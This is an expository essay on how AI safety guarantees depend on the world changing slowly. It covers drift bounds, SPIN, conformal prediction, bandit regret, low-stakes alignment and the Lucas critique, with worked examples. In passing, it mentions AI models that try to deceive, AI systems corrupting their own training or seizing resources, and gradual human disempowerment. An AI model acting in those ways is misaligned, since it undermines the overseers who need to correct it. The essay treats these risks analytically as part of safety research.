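# Smooth-Change Assumptions and the World's Response to Powerful AI

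## What the smooth-change assumption says

The smooth-change assumption is that an AI system's surroundings change by small, bounded amounts, either as time passes or when someone makes a small change to the system. Much reasoning about AI safety depends on it. Developers test a model under today's conditions and infer that it will behave acceptably next month. Regulators permit a release believing they can step in if it goes badly. Both inferences are reasonable when conditions stay similar and problems develop slowly. But releasing a powerful system may change those conditions, because investors, attackers, governments and ordinary users react to the system and to one another.

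Fraud detection shows the difficulty on a small scale. Suppose a retailer trains a model on last year's card payments, and the model catches 95 per cent of the frauds in records held back for testing. Once the retailer starts using the model, thieves whose payments fail try smaller sums, other cards and new accounts until something gets through. Within weeks the retailer faces kinds of fraud that last year's records do not contain. In *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce*, Tax, de Vries and colleagues (2021) describe this cycle from their work at the travel site Booking.com. They add that a retailer can take days or weeks to hear of a fraud the model missed, and has no proof of whether a blocked payment was fraudulent. The retailer therefore learns late, and from a skewed sample, that the 95 per cent figure, though still true of last year, is out of date.

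### Stationarity, drift and jumps

An environment is stationary if its rules and probabilities stay the same over time. *Change-point detection using the conditional entropy of ordinal patterns* (2015) formally defines stationarity as the condition that shifting any set of dates by the same interval does not change the joint probabilities of the observations. Drift is change that is small from one step to the next. A changepoint is a moment when the environment changes by a large amount at once. *Selective review of offline change point detection methods* (2018) models a record with changepoints as a series of stationary stretches separated by abrupt breaks, and the analyst has to estimate the dates of those breaks.

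Most environments are neither stationary nor lawless. For the middle ground mathematicians have the Lipschitz condition, a bound saying that the output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the input:

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L × |x − y|

The condition has to hold for every pair of inputs x and y, and L is the fixed multiple. With L = 3, changing the input by 0.1 can change the output by at most 0.3. A function with a jump doesn't satisfy the condition for any L, but one with a very steep slope does if L is large enough. Knowing that a function is Lipschitz is therefore of little use to a safety engineer without the value of L.

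### Four claims that go by one name

People who say that the world changes smoothly may be making any of four claims.

(a) Similar systems produce similar responses. On this reading, x in the formula is the system, and f(x) is the environment that forms around it after release. Machine-learning researchers call f the distribution map. Two fraud models that classify only one payment in ten thousand differently would face nearly the same thieves, making nearly the same attempts.

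(b) The environment changes at a bounded rate. Here x is time. Lecarpentier and Rachelson (2019), in *Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes, a Worst-Case Approach using Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, formalize this assumption for an agent that acts, collects rewards and moves from state to state. The probabilities of what follows an action may change by at most a constant times the elapsed time, and the rewards by at most another constant times the elapsed time. They remark that without such a bound the environment could evolve chaotically, which would be "both unrealistic and hard to solve". The difficulty is a good reason to want the bound, but it isn't evidence that the bound holds.

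Similar responses and a bounded rate are separate conditions, and either can hold without the other. Suppose two almost identical fraud models are running when a pandemic shuts the shops. Both meet the same sudden change in how people buy things, so the responses are similar but the rate has no useful bound. Now suppose a gang breaks even when one stolen card in ten works, and one model lets through slightly more than that while the other lets through slightly less. The gang settles in at the first model's retailer and drifts away from the other over a year. The change is slow, but a slight difference between the models leads to two quite different environments.

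(c) The change is exogenous, meaning that the deployed system did not cause it and the environment would have changed in the same way with another system or none. The opposite is deployment-induced change. Fraud departments face both kinds. *FraudFox* (2026), an account of a detection system in commercial use, separates the arms race with fraudsters from ordinary changes in business rules, such as a decision to investigate more cases next month. In the experience of Tax and colleagues, thieves mostly adapt gradually, shifting their effort towards whatever still works, whereas a redesigned payment page changes the data all at once when the code goes live. The thieves' adaptation therefore mostly stays within a bounded rate but is not exogenous, while the redesign is exogenous but too abrupt to stay within that bound. Tax and colleagues give no measurements and acknowledge that researchers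 have little insight into how fraudsters respond.

Exogeneity matters because it determines whether history can show what changes to expect. The years before deployment are a fair sample of the changes that would have come anyway, but they contain no examples of changes the system provokes. *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (2018) points out that most drift detectors treat drift as independent of the deployed classifier, even though an adversary's drift depends on that classifier.

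(d) Change is slower than correction time, which is the time needed to notice that a system has begun to fail and to repair, restrict or withdraw it. *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs* (2020) proves that when the environment's step-to-step change is bounded, the performance of any fixed policy also changes by at most some constant L per step. Over a correction time of T steps, the loss is then at most L × T, so correction is sure to come in time if the operator can tolerate a loss of that size. Suppose the share of fraud that gets through can rise by at most half a percentage point a day, and the retailer can tolerate a rise of five points. The retailer then has ten days to correct the problem. If the evidence takes three weeks to arrive, the share may have risen by ten and a half points, despite the limit on its daily change. A faulty payment page, by contrast, is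 a sudden jump, but it does little harm if engineers can restore the old page within the hour.

### Abrupt on what scale?

An event that looks abrupt when measured daily can look smooth when measured by the decade. *Unsupervised Change Point Detection for heterogeneous sensor signals* (2023) counts a change as abrupt if it is very quick relative to the interval between measurements, so abruptness depends partly on how often the instrument takes them. Coarse measurement can also hide how fast a change happened. When a cold interval called the Younger Dryas ended about 11,500 years ago, most of the warming in Greenland took about ten years. The US National Research Council's *Abrupt Climate Change* (2002) warns that its chart of hundred-year averages somewhat obscures this speed.

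That report offers two definitions of abruptness. In the technical sense, a change is abrupt when a system crosses a threshold and moves to a new state faster than the cause was moving. For planners, a change is abrupt when it is so fast and unexpected that human or natural systems have difficulty adapting. The second definition is the useful one for safety, and it makes correction time the relevant timescale. In ten years, a software company can rewrite its product several times, while a forest cannot move. A legislature's speed is somewhere in between.

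### Smooth does not mean slow, predictable or harmless

*Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* (2019), an essay on AI forecasting, uses programs that generate pictures of faces to illustrate that smooth change can be fast. In 2014 these programs produced crude black-and-white images, and by late 2018 they produced nearly photographic ones. No single project leapt ahead of the rest. Each paper improved a little on the last, but new papers came out quickly.

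Smooth change need not be predictable either. The agent that Lecarpentier and Rachelson study knows the current environment and how fast it can change, but not in which direction, so it plans for the worst change possible within that limit. A sudden change can be known well in advance, as when a tax rate rises at midnight on a date fixed years ahead.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that smooth change can still be harmful. In its account, economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly because people influence them through deliberate acts such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because they cannot run without human work. As AI takes over that work, both kinds of influence weaken. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to please its citizens, and firms that gain by replacing workers can spend the gains on lobbying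 for further replacement. The result could be an effectively irreversible loss of human influence, even without a leap in AI capability or a plot by AI systems. The economy may look healthy on the usual measures throughout.

Here the environment changes at a bounded rate throughout, but correction still fails because voters, workers and consumers gradually lose the leverage they would need to change course. The calculation with L and T treated T as a constant, whereas in this case T grows with every year of delay.

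The argument rests on incentives and on parallels such as oil-rich states that can neglect their taxpayers. It shows what could happen, but not how likely it is. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that it assumes AI will spread smoothly and with little opposition, and that feedback will only make matters worse. Jedlička argues that people would instead notice, organise and fight, and the path would branch or reverse. The historical evidence for this objection is suggestive at best, and Jedlička calls the analogies mainly heuristic. Even so, the objection doesn't support relying on smooth change, because any resistance may well come in bursts.

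### Steady capabilities and the world's response

Most of the debate about smoothness in AI is about takeoff, or whether the abilities of AI systems will grow steadily or leap. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) assumes "approximate continuity", meaning that general capabilities rise fairly smoothly with computing power, research effort and data. It expressly assumes nothing about how quickly this will happen, since AI that speeds up research could compress years of input into a short time. The assumption allows for surprises as long as they are not too large, too frequent or too general. It concerns what models can do, and how a bank, an army or a few million users will react to a model is a separate question that scaling curves don't cover.

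Jan Kulveit, the lead author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, argued earlier in the 2022 post *Continuity Assumptions* that intuitions about smoothness underlie many disagreements over AI safety. The post contrasts a true step with a slope that looks like one from a distance. A slope has intermediate systems, such as models that try to deceive but do it badly, so researchers get more than one attempt and can slow down when a dangerous quantity starts rising faster. Kulveit adds that assumptions about continuity in different dimensions are independent in principle, but "in practice, they seem strongly correlated".

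This is an impression, not a survey finding, but Kulveit's explanation is plausible. People carry over a habit from their mathematical training, and once they have assumed a jump in one variable, they readily assume jumps in others. If so, the correlation reflects how people think and gives no reason to believe that capabilities and social responses move together in the world. It also gives some reason to suspect that people who expect capabilities to grow steadily have taken a steady response for granted. One reader replied to the post that the choice between continuous and discontinuous models may matter less than whether change comes faster than people can effectively respond.

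Steady growth in ability can produce a rapid change in results. *AI can suddenly become dangerous despite gradual progress*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives an example from Andy Jones of the AI company Anthropic. Chess programs improved by about 50 points a year on the Elo rating scale for forty years. In 2000 a grandmaster could expect to win 90 per cent of games against a computer, and ten years later to lose 90 per cent. (These figures do not quite match, since under the standard Elo formula a 500-point change takes a player's expected score from about 81 per cent to 19 per cent, and the swing Jones describes would need about 760 points.) The same post describes coding assistants going from somewhat useful to transformative between February and November 2025, through a series of ordinary new versions. The chess world had ample time to adjust over ten years, but nine months is short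 for a software firm with annual budgets and even shorter for a university that trains programmers.

Chess and coding concern only what machines can achieve. People's responses add further jumps, because people decide when to adopt, watch what rivals do, and act on forecasts. Jedlička uses "social singularity" for a break in social life caused by the expectation of a technical threshold, possibly before anyone has reached it. In that case the response jumps while capabilities are still on trend. The National Research Council's *Abrupt Impacts of Climate Change* (2013) draws a similar distinction between abrupt changes in the climate and abrupt impacts of gradual climate change. It treats "abrupt" as relative to expectations, which mostly extrapolate the recent past.

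*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) distinguishes the growth of capabilities from their spread through the economy. It also considers the opposite mismatch, in which laboratories make fast progress that has no immediate economic effect. Outsiders would then see little of that progress until the laboratories chose to deploy it.

### The argument to be tested

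The case against relying on smooth change has four premises, and evidence could overturn any of them.

1. Many guarantees of an AI system's safety need the change in its surroundings to have a bound. An equally strong guarantee that held without any bound would refute this for the cases it covered. Lecarpentier and Rachelson mention work by Even-Dar and colleagues that goes part of the way: it sets no limit on how rewards change, and still ensures that the agent's average shortfall against the best single fixed policy shrinks towards zero. But it holds the rest of the environment fixed, and in a changing world the best fixed policy may be a poor one.

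2. Deploying an AI system changes its surroundings. This would be false if places that received a system and similar places that did not went on to change in the same way. Fraud detection already supports the premise on a small scale.

3. Some of these deployment-induced changes are abrupt, in the technical sense that the response moves faster than its cause. The premise would fail if reactions to AI had always grown in proportion to the systems that provoked them, and if every apparent jump turned out to have another cause. The gradual adaptation of fraudsters counts mildly against it.

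4. Some of these abrupt changes outrun correction. The contrary evidence would be a record of people noticing each jump and repairing, restricting or withdrawing the system before serious harm. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) warns that regulators, legal frameworks and democratic procedures might lag behind a rapid acceleration in AI, which is a forecast and not yet an observation. Google DeepMind's paper points to a possible way out, since AI could also speed up the work of monitoring and repair.

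If all four premises hold, some guarantees stop holding because of the releases they were supposed to cover. How much that matters depends on how often it happens and how bad it is. A harmful jump in one of every thousand releases would satisfy the premises and might call for insurance and a well-rehearsed emergency procedure. A rate of one in three would be a reason not to base any release on such a guarantee.

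## Safety guarantees that depend on slow change

Any guarantee about how a system will behave next month rests on data from earlier months, so its proof needs a condition connecting the two periods. The condition often takes only a line or two and is easy to overlook, but its exact form determines which changes in the world would void the guarantee.

### Replacing a policy that already works

A doctor whose patient is doing well on a schedule of insulin doses will want to change it only for something at least as good. *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs* makes this a formal requirement. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an episode is one run of the task, such as a day of treatment. An algorithm receives the records of k past episodes and proposes a policy for use δ episodes later. It must satisfy

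Pr(new policy performs at least as well as the existing one in episode k + δ) ≥ 1 − α

where α is the risk of error that the user accepts. With α = 0.05, the algorithm may install a worse policy at most 5 per cent of the time. "Safe" is a relative term here. If some change in the world ruins both policies, the new one still meets the requirement provided it does no worse than the old.

The paper's algorithm, SPIN, runs in a loop:

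1. Split the recorded episodes into a training set and a test set.
2. Estimate how a candidate policy would have performed in each past episode. SPIN does this by giving more weight to recorded actions that the candidate would have been likelier to take.
3. Fit a curve through these estimates and extend it to the future episode. Repeatedly flipping the signs of the errors around the curve at random, and refitting, gives a confidence interval for the forecast.
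4. Search the training set for the candidate whose forecast has the highest lower limit.
5. Install that candidate only if, on the test set, the lower limit of its forecast is above the upper limit of the existing policy's forecast. Otherwise keep the existing policy.
6. Collect more data with the policy now in force, and start again.

Step 1 splits the data because a search through many candidates will find some that suit the data used in the search only by chance.

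The SPIN paper acknowledges two restrictions on the change its method can handle. The change must be exogenous, and the performance of every policy must vary smoothly, without breaks. Both restrictions matter at step 3. Extending a curve makes sense only if no break lies ahead, and the paper's examples of breaks are a robot that suffers damage, receives new sensors or faces a completely new task. Extending the curve also assumes that the new policy won't change it, since the curve describes a world in which the old policies were running.

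One might hope to avoid fitting a curve by using a Lipschitz condition on the environment itself. That yields the limit L on how much performance can change per episode, for which the same paper gives the formula

L = γR_max ε_P/(1−γ)² + ε_R/(1−γ)

R_max is the largest reward or penalty possible in one step. ε_P limits the total change between episodes in the probabilities of an action's outcomes, summed over all outcomes, and ε_R limits the change in the average reward. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later steps count. When it is close to 1, distant consequences count almost in full.

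With γ = 0.99, R_max = 1, ε_P = 0.001 and ε_R = 0, rewards stay fixed and at most 0.05% of the probability moves between outcomes in each episode. L is then 0.99 × 0.001/0.0001 = 9.9, on a scale from −100 to 100, even though most people would call this environment nearly stationary. After about 20 episodes, the permitted change covers the whole scale, so the bound no longer rules out any change.

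The squared term causes this, because a small shift at each step compounds over the many steps that count. With γ = 0.9, the same shift gives L = 0.09 on a scale from −10 to 10, and the bound stays informative for about 220 episodes. A better proof wouldn't tighten the bound in the first case, since the paper constructs an environment in which performance changes by exactly the amount the formula allows. This kind of guarantee is therefore weakest for the systems people worry about most, those whose actions have long-lasting consequences.

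For this reason, the SPIN researchers assume smooth performance directly and suggest that users test how well the curve fits before relying on it. Such a test can show that the curve fits past data poorly, but it can't detect a future jump.

They tried SPIN in two simulations. In one, a recommender system serves a user whose interests vary with the seasons. In the other, a controller sets insulin doses for a patient whose sensitivity to insulin varies. They compared SPIN with a similar method that also tests for safety but assumes a stationary world. For the recommender, the table gives the percentage of cases in which each method broke the safety requirement at different speeds of change, where 0 means no change. The target was 5 per cent.

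| Method | Speed 0 | Speed 1 | Speed 2 | Speed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN | 0.0 | 4.7 | 6.4 | 6.6 |
| Safety test that assumes a stationary world | 0.0 | 19.8 | 15.3 | 11.9 |
| Allows for change, but no safety test | 9.4 | 37.6 | 40.2 | 38.6 |

The stationary method did worst when the world changed slowly. When change was fast, noisy data widened the method's confidence intervals, so it usually kept the existing policy. When change was slow, the intervals stayed narrow, and the method switched to policies suited to conditions that were disappearing. The researchers conclude that slow changes can be "more deceptive" than fast ones, which contradicts the common view that assuming a stationary world does little harm when change is gradual.

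SPIN itself somewhat overshot the target. Its confidence intervals are only approximate with finite data, and it reuses test data to reduce how much it must collect. In the insulin simulation, it stayed close to the target even though performance was not guaranteed to follow the assumed curve, which suggests the method tolerates a moderately wrong curve. Neither simulation included a jump or a user who reacted to the new policy, so the results don't show how badly SPIN fails when its two restrictions don't hold.

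### Error bars with a guaranteed hit rate

Conformal prediction is a way of putting error bars around the output of any predictive model. Suppose a retailer's model forecasts each day's losses to fraud, and the retailer has 99 days of results that the model was not trained on. The retailer ranks the 99 errors by size, finds that the 90th smallest is £4,000, and gives every new forecast as plus or minus £4,000. If the days are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would leave all the probabilities unchanged, then tomorrow's error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. It therefore falls among the smallest 90 with a probability of at least 90 per cent. This hit rate, which statisticians call coverage, holds even if the model is bad, though the bars will then be wide.

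Exchangeability fails when the timing of observations matters. In *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022) worked out how much this can reduce coverage. Their method gives older errors less weight, with an error from j steps ago weighted by ρ^j, where ρ is slightly below 1. They measure the distance between past and present conditions by total variation, the largest difference in the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap.

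For independent observations, they derive two bounds:

- Under drift of at most ε per step, the loss of coverage is at most 2ε/(1−ρ).
- After a changepoint k steps ago, with stable conditions since, the loss is at most ρ^k.

With ρ = 0.99 and ε = 0.0001, drift causes a loss of at most 0.02, so a 90 per cent target still guarantees at least 88 per cent for as long as the drift continues. At the moment of a jump, k is 0 and the changepoint bound on the loss is 1, so there is no guarantee. The bound falls to about 0.37 after 100 steps and 0.05 after 300, and takes about 390 steps to reach the 0.02 of the drift case. Barber and colleagues note that if the new observation bears no resemblance to the old ones, no method could do better without further assumptions.

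Forgetting old data faster shortens the wait. With ρ = 0.95, the changepoint bound falls below 0.05 in about 60 steps. But the error bars then rest on the equivalent of about 20 observations instead of 100, which makes them less steady and often wider, even when no jump occurs. For a 90 per cent target, ρ can't go below 0.9, because the formula then gives bars of infinite width.

In a simulation, Barber and colleagues tested the standard method, which weights all errors equally, on three kinds of data, with a target coverage of 0.90. Its average coverage was 0.900 when conditions stayed the same, 0.835 with two changepoints and 0.838 with steady drift. Although the last two averages were similar, coverage declined gradually under drift but dropped steeply after each changepoint before recovering.

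An average can hide almost any drop in coverage if the drop is short enough. Suppose, hypothetically, that coverage was 0.88 on 1,700 of the simulation's 1,900 predictions per run and 0.45 on the other 200, the hundred after each of the two jumps. The average would also be 0.835. An operator who looked at the annual average would see a modest shortfall, even though the error bars had missed the true value more than half the time in the two periods after the jumps.

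Weighting both the error bars and the model fitting with ρ = 0.99 raised average coverage substantially, to 90.6 per cent with changepoints and 90.7 per cent with drift. Weighting also helped on real Australian electricity records from 1996 to 1999, where the standard method covered 85.2 per cent and the weighted version 89.3 per cent. When the same records were shuffled, the standard method covered 89.9 per cent, so its earlier shortfall came from change over time and not from some other feature of the electricity data.

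Safety work faces a further difficulty because these losses add to the error rate instead of multiplying it. A loss of 0.02 hardly matters if one miss in ten is acceptable, but if the limit is one miss in a thousand, the same loss could bring the total to 21 misses in a thousand, even though the drift in the example is very mild.

The standard theory also supposes that the model stays put, while developers now keep training models as data arrive. Cheng, Liang and Barber (2026), in *Rolling Conformal Prediction in Sequential Model Training*, extend the guarantee to that case. Each new observation first tests the current model and then joins its training data. However the model evolves, coverage is at least 1 − 2α if the data are exchangeable, so a nominal 90 per cent means at least 80 per cent in the worst case. For independent data that change over time, they prove that coverage is at least

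1 − 2α − (2/n) × (the sum of the distances between each of the n past distributions and the present one)

The guarantee recovers slowly from a jump because all past observations count equally here. Suppose 1,000 observations arrive, conditions then change completely, and the target coverage is 90 per cent. The bound stays at or below zero until another 1,500 observations arrive, and the penalty falls to 0.05 only after 39,000. Steady drift also weakens the guarantee. At ε = 0.0001 per step, the penalty is about 0.1 after 1,000 observations and keeps growing, because ever older data stay in the sum. These are worst cases, and in the paper's experiment with linear regression on unchanging data, coverage was very close to the nominal level. But even with continual training, the guarantee depends on slow change.

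Another family of methods does not assume slow change. These methods adjust the error bars after each hit or miss, so that the long-run share of hits approaches the target. Cheng and colleagues note that this can work for essentially any stream of data, even one chosen by an adversary, but that it typically guarantees only the long-run average, not the coverage at a given moment. Over ten years of daily forecasts, a 90 per cent target allows 365 misses, and thirty of them could fall in the one month when the forecasts mattered.

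### A budget for total change

The condition in online learning, the study of algorithms that learn while they act, is less strict. In the standard problem, a gambler must find the best of K slot machines while playing them. If the payouts change over time, the best machine may differ from one round to the next. The gambler's regret is the difference between their expected winnings and those of an oracle that always plays the current best machine.

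*Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization* (Besbes, Gur and Zeevi, 2013) proposed a variation budget, a cap on the total change over the whole period, in place of a speed limit. *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards* (2014), by the same researchers, applied the budget to slot machines. There, the largest change in any machine's average payout each round, summed over T rounds, may not exceed V_T. The change can happen gradually or in a few large shocks. With payouts between 0 and 1, a single jump of 0.5 uses as much of the budget as 500 steps of 0.001.

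The smallest regret that any strategy can guarantee then grows in proportion to

(K V_T)^(1/3) × T^(2/3)

apart from a factor that grows only with the logarithm of K. With two machines and a budget of 3, and leaving constants aside, this comes to about 18 per cent of the rounds when T is 1,000 and 1.8 per cent when T is a million. The gambler who plays long enough does nearly as well as the oracle, even if the whole budget went on sudden jumps.

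That works only while the budget grows more slowly than T, which allows a few jumps but not jumps at a steady rate. If payouts keep jumping by 0.5 every hundred rounds, V_T grows in proportion to T, and the formula gives a regret of about 22 per cent however long the game lasts. Besbes and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of problems, some strategy can close the gap to the oracle if and only if the budget grows more slowly than T.

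As in conformal prediction, there is a tradeoff between remembering and forgetting, because old observations reduce noise but may mislead. A common remedy is to restart learning at intervals, and the right interval depends on how much change to expect. *Constrained Feedback Learning for Non-Stationary Multi-Armed Bandits* (2025) applies this to a learner that can make only a limited number of observations. The algorithm divides the period into batches and observes results only in the first part of each. One version takes V_T as an input, so someone has to estimate, before learning starts, how much the world will change. Data from past seasons may provide that estimate for slot machines or advertisements, but no such data exist for the first release of a new kind of AI system.

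Exogeneity comes in more quietly. In the 2013 model, the world's sequence of changes may be the worst possible for the chosen strategy, but it doesn't respond to the individual actions as they happen. Besbes and colleagues contrast this with the older adversarial model, in which conditions can shift at any time in reaction to what the learner does. They consider that model too pessimistic for most applications. This is a reasonable judgement about setting prices or managing stock. It is much less reasonable for a fraud filter, whose opponents watch which payments go through. (Researchers on performative prediction, the study of models that change the data they predict, have regret results for that situation.)

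A regret bound has two limits as a safety guarantee. It covers only the total, so it allows heavy losses right after a jump if later rounds make up for them. It also assumes that payouts lie between 0 and 1, which rules out ruin from the start because the learner can't lose more than 1 in any round.

### When no single decision matters much

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano makes that exclusion explicit in the post *Low stakes alignment*. He calls a situation low-stakes if people care about the AI's average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain, and very little about any small number of its decisions. He argues that developers in such a situation can stop worrying about differences between past and future inputs, because when the inputs change, the model does little damage before retraining adapts it.

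In the formal version, let d be the most that one decision can cost, supposing the AI behaves well ever after. Let k now stand for the latency, the number of decisions the AI makes before a model trained on today's data can take over. The goal is for the total loss over T decisions, compared with a well-aligned model, to be at most of the order of

d × k × √T

Suppose each decision can cost at most £1 and the AI makes a million of them. Ignoring constants, with a latency of 100 the guarantee limits the loss to £100,000, or 10p per decision. With a latency of 10,000 the limit is £10 million, ten times what the AI could lose by getting every decision wrong. The guarantee is useful only if the damage possible before retraining, d × k, is small compared with what is at stake overall.

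The formula doesn't limit how fast the inputs change, so it allows a sudden shift in what users ask for. In place of that limit, it has a condition similar to requiring that correction arrive in time, but with the loss measured in decisions instead of days.

The argument has gaps, most of which Christiano points out. The √T rate is a theorem for convex problems, roughly those in which every downhill path leads to the same lowest point, and training a neural network isn't one of them. Christiano expects a similar result anyway, partly because poor optimization would also hold back the aligned model used for comparison. The argument also assumes a perfect measure of how good each decision was, but some consequences take years to appear. Christiano presents the low-stakes case as one part of the alignment problem, which researchers can usefully tackle first, and handling catastrophes as the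 other. He doesn't claim that real deployments are low-stakes.

One condition is that AI systems can't quickly corrupt their own training or seize resources from people. Christiano warns that even then, things could deteriorate through thousands of small steps that nobody understands, much like the gradual loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe. One commenter on the post now thinks the low-stakes part is mostly solved. If that is right, most of the remaining danger lies in cases where the assumption fails.

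The guarantee can fail because of how people respond to a release, since d and k depend on how they use the system. A model that suggests medical doses to a few researchers, who check each one, is low-stakes. If hospitals start to act on its suggestions unchecked, d rises even though the model hasn't changed. If a million people adopt it in a week, k rises too, because the system makes many more decisions before developers can retrain it. Copies of the model also share its flaws, so a single flaw may produce thousands of bad decisions in an hour. Developers who measured the stakes before release would have done so before people relied on the system.

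### Change that the system causes

SPIN excludes changes that a policy itself causes. Yash Chandak, who led that work, later studied such changes with another group. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments* (Chandak, Shankar and colleagues, 2023) calls change from outside causes passive and change caused by deploying a policy active. Many real settings have both. Public health, for instance, changes with new hospitals and also with the treatments that earlier policies made available.

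Their simplest example is a robot that does one job a day. Walking earns a reward of 8 and running earns 10, but running wears the motors, which reduces every later reward, whether for walking or running. If each run cuts later rewards by 1 per cent, a robot that always runs earns less than 8 a day after 23 runs, and by day 48 its total has fallen behind that of a robot that always walked.

A method designed for passive change measures the decline but models it as something that would have happened anyway, like rust. On any given day running still beats walking by a quarter, so the method selects running again, which wears the motors further. The policy is wrong even though change is slow and the records are accurate, because the method attributes the decline to the wrong cause.

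The remedy is an algorithm called OPEN, which predicts how a policy would perform if deployed. It first estimates how the policy would have performed in each past episode, as SPIN does. It also corrects for the fact that the records show how conditions changed from day to day under the policy in use at the time. If the robot mostly walked, for example, they show slow wear. OPEN therefore gives more weight to the days on which the robot happened to act as the new policy would, and uses them to estimate how performance changes after such a day. Because the estimates are noisy, it uses each earlier day's estimate to reduce the noise in the next before fitting the trend. Finally, it applies the trend repeatedly to forecast later episodes.

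In one demonstration, the robot mostly walked for 2,000 episodes, while the policy being evaluated mostly ran. OPEN correctly forecast that performance would fall faster after the switch to running than it had at any point in the recorded data. Chandak and colleagues also tested OPEN on a car with wearing motors, on insulin treatment, and on the dispatch of air ambulances whose service slows with heavy use. OPEN generally predicted better than a method that ignored change and one that allowed only for passive change. All the tests were simulations, and OPEN's estimates could still be very noisy when change was rapid.

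OPEN works under two conditions that a new AI system may not meet. One is that the old policy must have taken, at least occasionally, every action that the new one would take. If a robot has never run, for example, there are no records of what running does to its motors. The same is true of how the world reacts to a capability that no earlier system had.

The other condition, which Chandak and colleagues call higher-order stationarity, is that the world may change but the way it changes must stay fixed. In every episode, the same performance and policy today must give the same probabilities for tomorrow's performance. This is plausible for motors, because metal wears according to the load on it, not according to what anyone expects. But people who learn of a new policy may change how they respond, which is why the economist Robert Lucas objected to treating such patterns as fixed.

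## The Lucas critique: people change their behaviour when the rules change

By the early 1970s governments were using large statistical models to judge economic policies. Modellers estimated from post-war data how households and firms had responded to incomes, taxes and prices, then used those estimates to predict the effects of a proposed policy. Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), argued that such simulations could "in principle, provide no useful information" about what the policy would do. Even a modeller who knew exactly how people behaved under the old policy would go wrong, because people would behave differently under the new one.

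### The syllogism

Lucas condensed the essay into a syllogism with two premises:

1. An economic model consists of people's decision rules, such as how much a household spends at a given income, and each rule is the best one for the person who follows it.
2. The best decision rule depends on how incomes, prices, taxes and other relevant quantities behave over time, and it changes systematically when their behaviour changes.

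Policy partly determines the conditions people respond to, so any change of policy will systematically alter a model of their behaviour. The old models treated next year's economy as a function F(y, x, θ, ε) of this year's economy y, the policy settings x, fixed numbers θ that describe people's behaviour, and chance ε. Lucas replaced θ with θ(λ), where λ describes the rule by which the government sets x. A new rule then changes x and also changes how people respond to x, and the old models left out this second effect.

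The first premise is easier to attack. People who act from habit, or who never hear of the new policy, may carry on as before, and the old relationship may survive. Lucas partly allowed for this, since he thought people's responses were predictable only when they and the forecaster understood the policy in the same way. But the argument still holds as long as some people look ahead when they decide and revise their expectations when policy changes, even if they don't calculate perfectly.

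A tax example shows how large the second effect can be. Economists had estimated how a tax credit for buying equipment affects investment by assuming that firms expect every tax change to last. But a firm that expects the credit to end next year has an extra reason to buy now. Using a cost of capital of 14 per cent a year and depreciation of 15 per cent, Lucas calculated that switching on a frequent but always short-lived credit raises the stock of equipment firms want about seven times as much as a permanent credit of the same size. For a credit that is off for five years on average and then on for one, the ratio is about 4.5. These figures are rough because they assume that firms adjust fully within a year.

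The models still forecast well, a success that Lucas called "unquestioned" and attributed to the forecasters' working habits. They ignored data from before 1947, re-estimated their equations often, and shifted an equation up or down when its recent errors were all in the same direction. These habits work when the parameters θ drift, because a forecast for the next quarter needs only the latest θ. Predicting the effects of a new policy over ten years requires knowing how θ will change, and if it drifts at random, the uncertainty grows without limit. A good record in short-term forecasting is therefore no evidence that a model can evaluate an untried policy.

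### A worked example

Lucas's main target was the Phillips curve, the tendency of inflation to be high when unemployment is low. A simple version is

π = π^e − (u − 5)

where π is inflation, π^e is the inflation people expect and u is unemployment, all in per cent. Suppose people have expected 2 per cent inflation for decades. The planner's data then lie along the line π = 7 − u, and the planner concludes that the country can have 4 per cent unemployment for ever at the price of 3 per cent inflation.

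Suppose first that people adjust their expectations slowly, correcting half of the previous year's error each year. The planner can hold unemployment at 4 per cent and let inflation vary, or hold inflation at 3 per cent and let unemployment vary.

| Year | Inflation if unemployment is held at 4% | Unemployment if inflation is held at 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 4.0 | 4.75 |
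| 5 | 5.0 | 4.94 |
| 10 | 7.5 | 5.0 |

In the first year the planner looks right. After that, holding unemployment down raises inflation by another half a point every year, indefinitely. If the planner instead holds inflation at 3 per cent, the remaining gain in jobs halves each year. Both paths are smooth, and a forecaster who re-estimated the curve every year would never be off by more than half a point.

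Suppose the government announces a target of 3 per cent inflation and everyone believes it at once. Expected inflation goes straight to 3 per cent, so unemployment stays at 5 per cent instead of falling. If firms and unions build the new target into prices and wages a year before the policy starts, inflation reaches 3 per cent while the government is still following the old policy. A promise of 4 per cent unemployment for ever would be worse, because inflation would be one point higher than whatever rate people expected, so no expectation could be correct.

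In Lucas's own version the slope of the curve changes as well. Producers see the price of their own goods rise, but can't tell at once whether those goods are in demand or all prices are rising. The strength of their response is proportional to

τ² / (σ² + τ²)

where τ² is the variance of relative prices and σ² is the variance of the general price level around what people expected. If the two are equal, producers respond at half strength. If erratic policy then triples σ², they respond at a quarter. A government that tries to exploit the curve by surprise therefore makes it steeper, so that each cut in unemployment costs more extra inflation.

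### How fast the old relationship fails

The critique shows that an old relationship may not survive a new policy, but not that it will break down suddenly. In the example, the same equation produced either a drift of half a point a year or a jump on the first day, depending on how quickly people's beliefs changed. Lucas thought adaptation would be slow "in most (though not all) cases", which is why forecasters could keep up by continually re-estimating.

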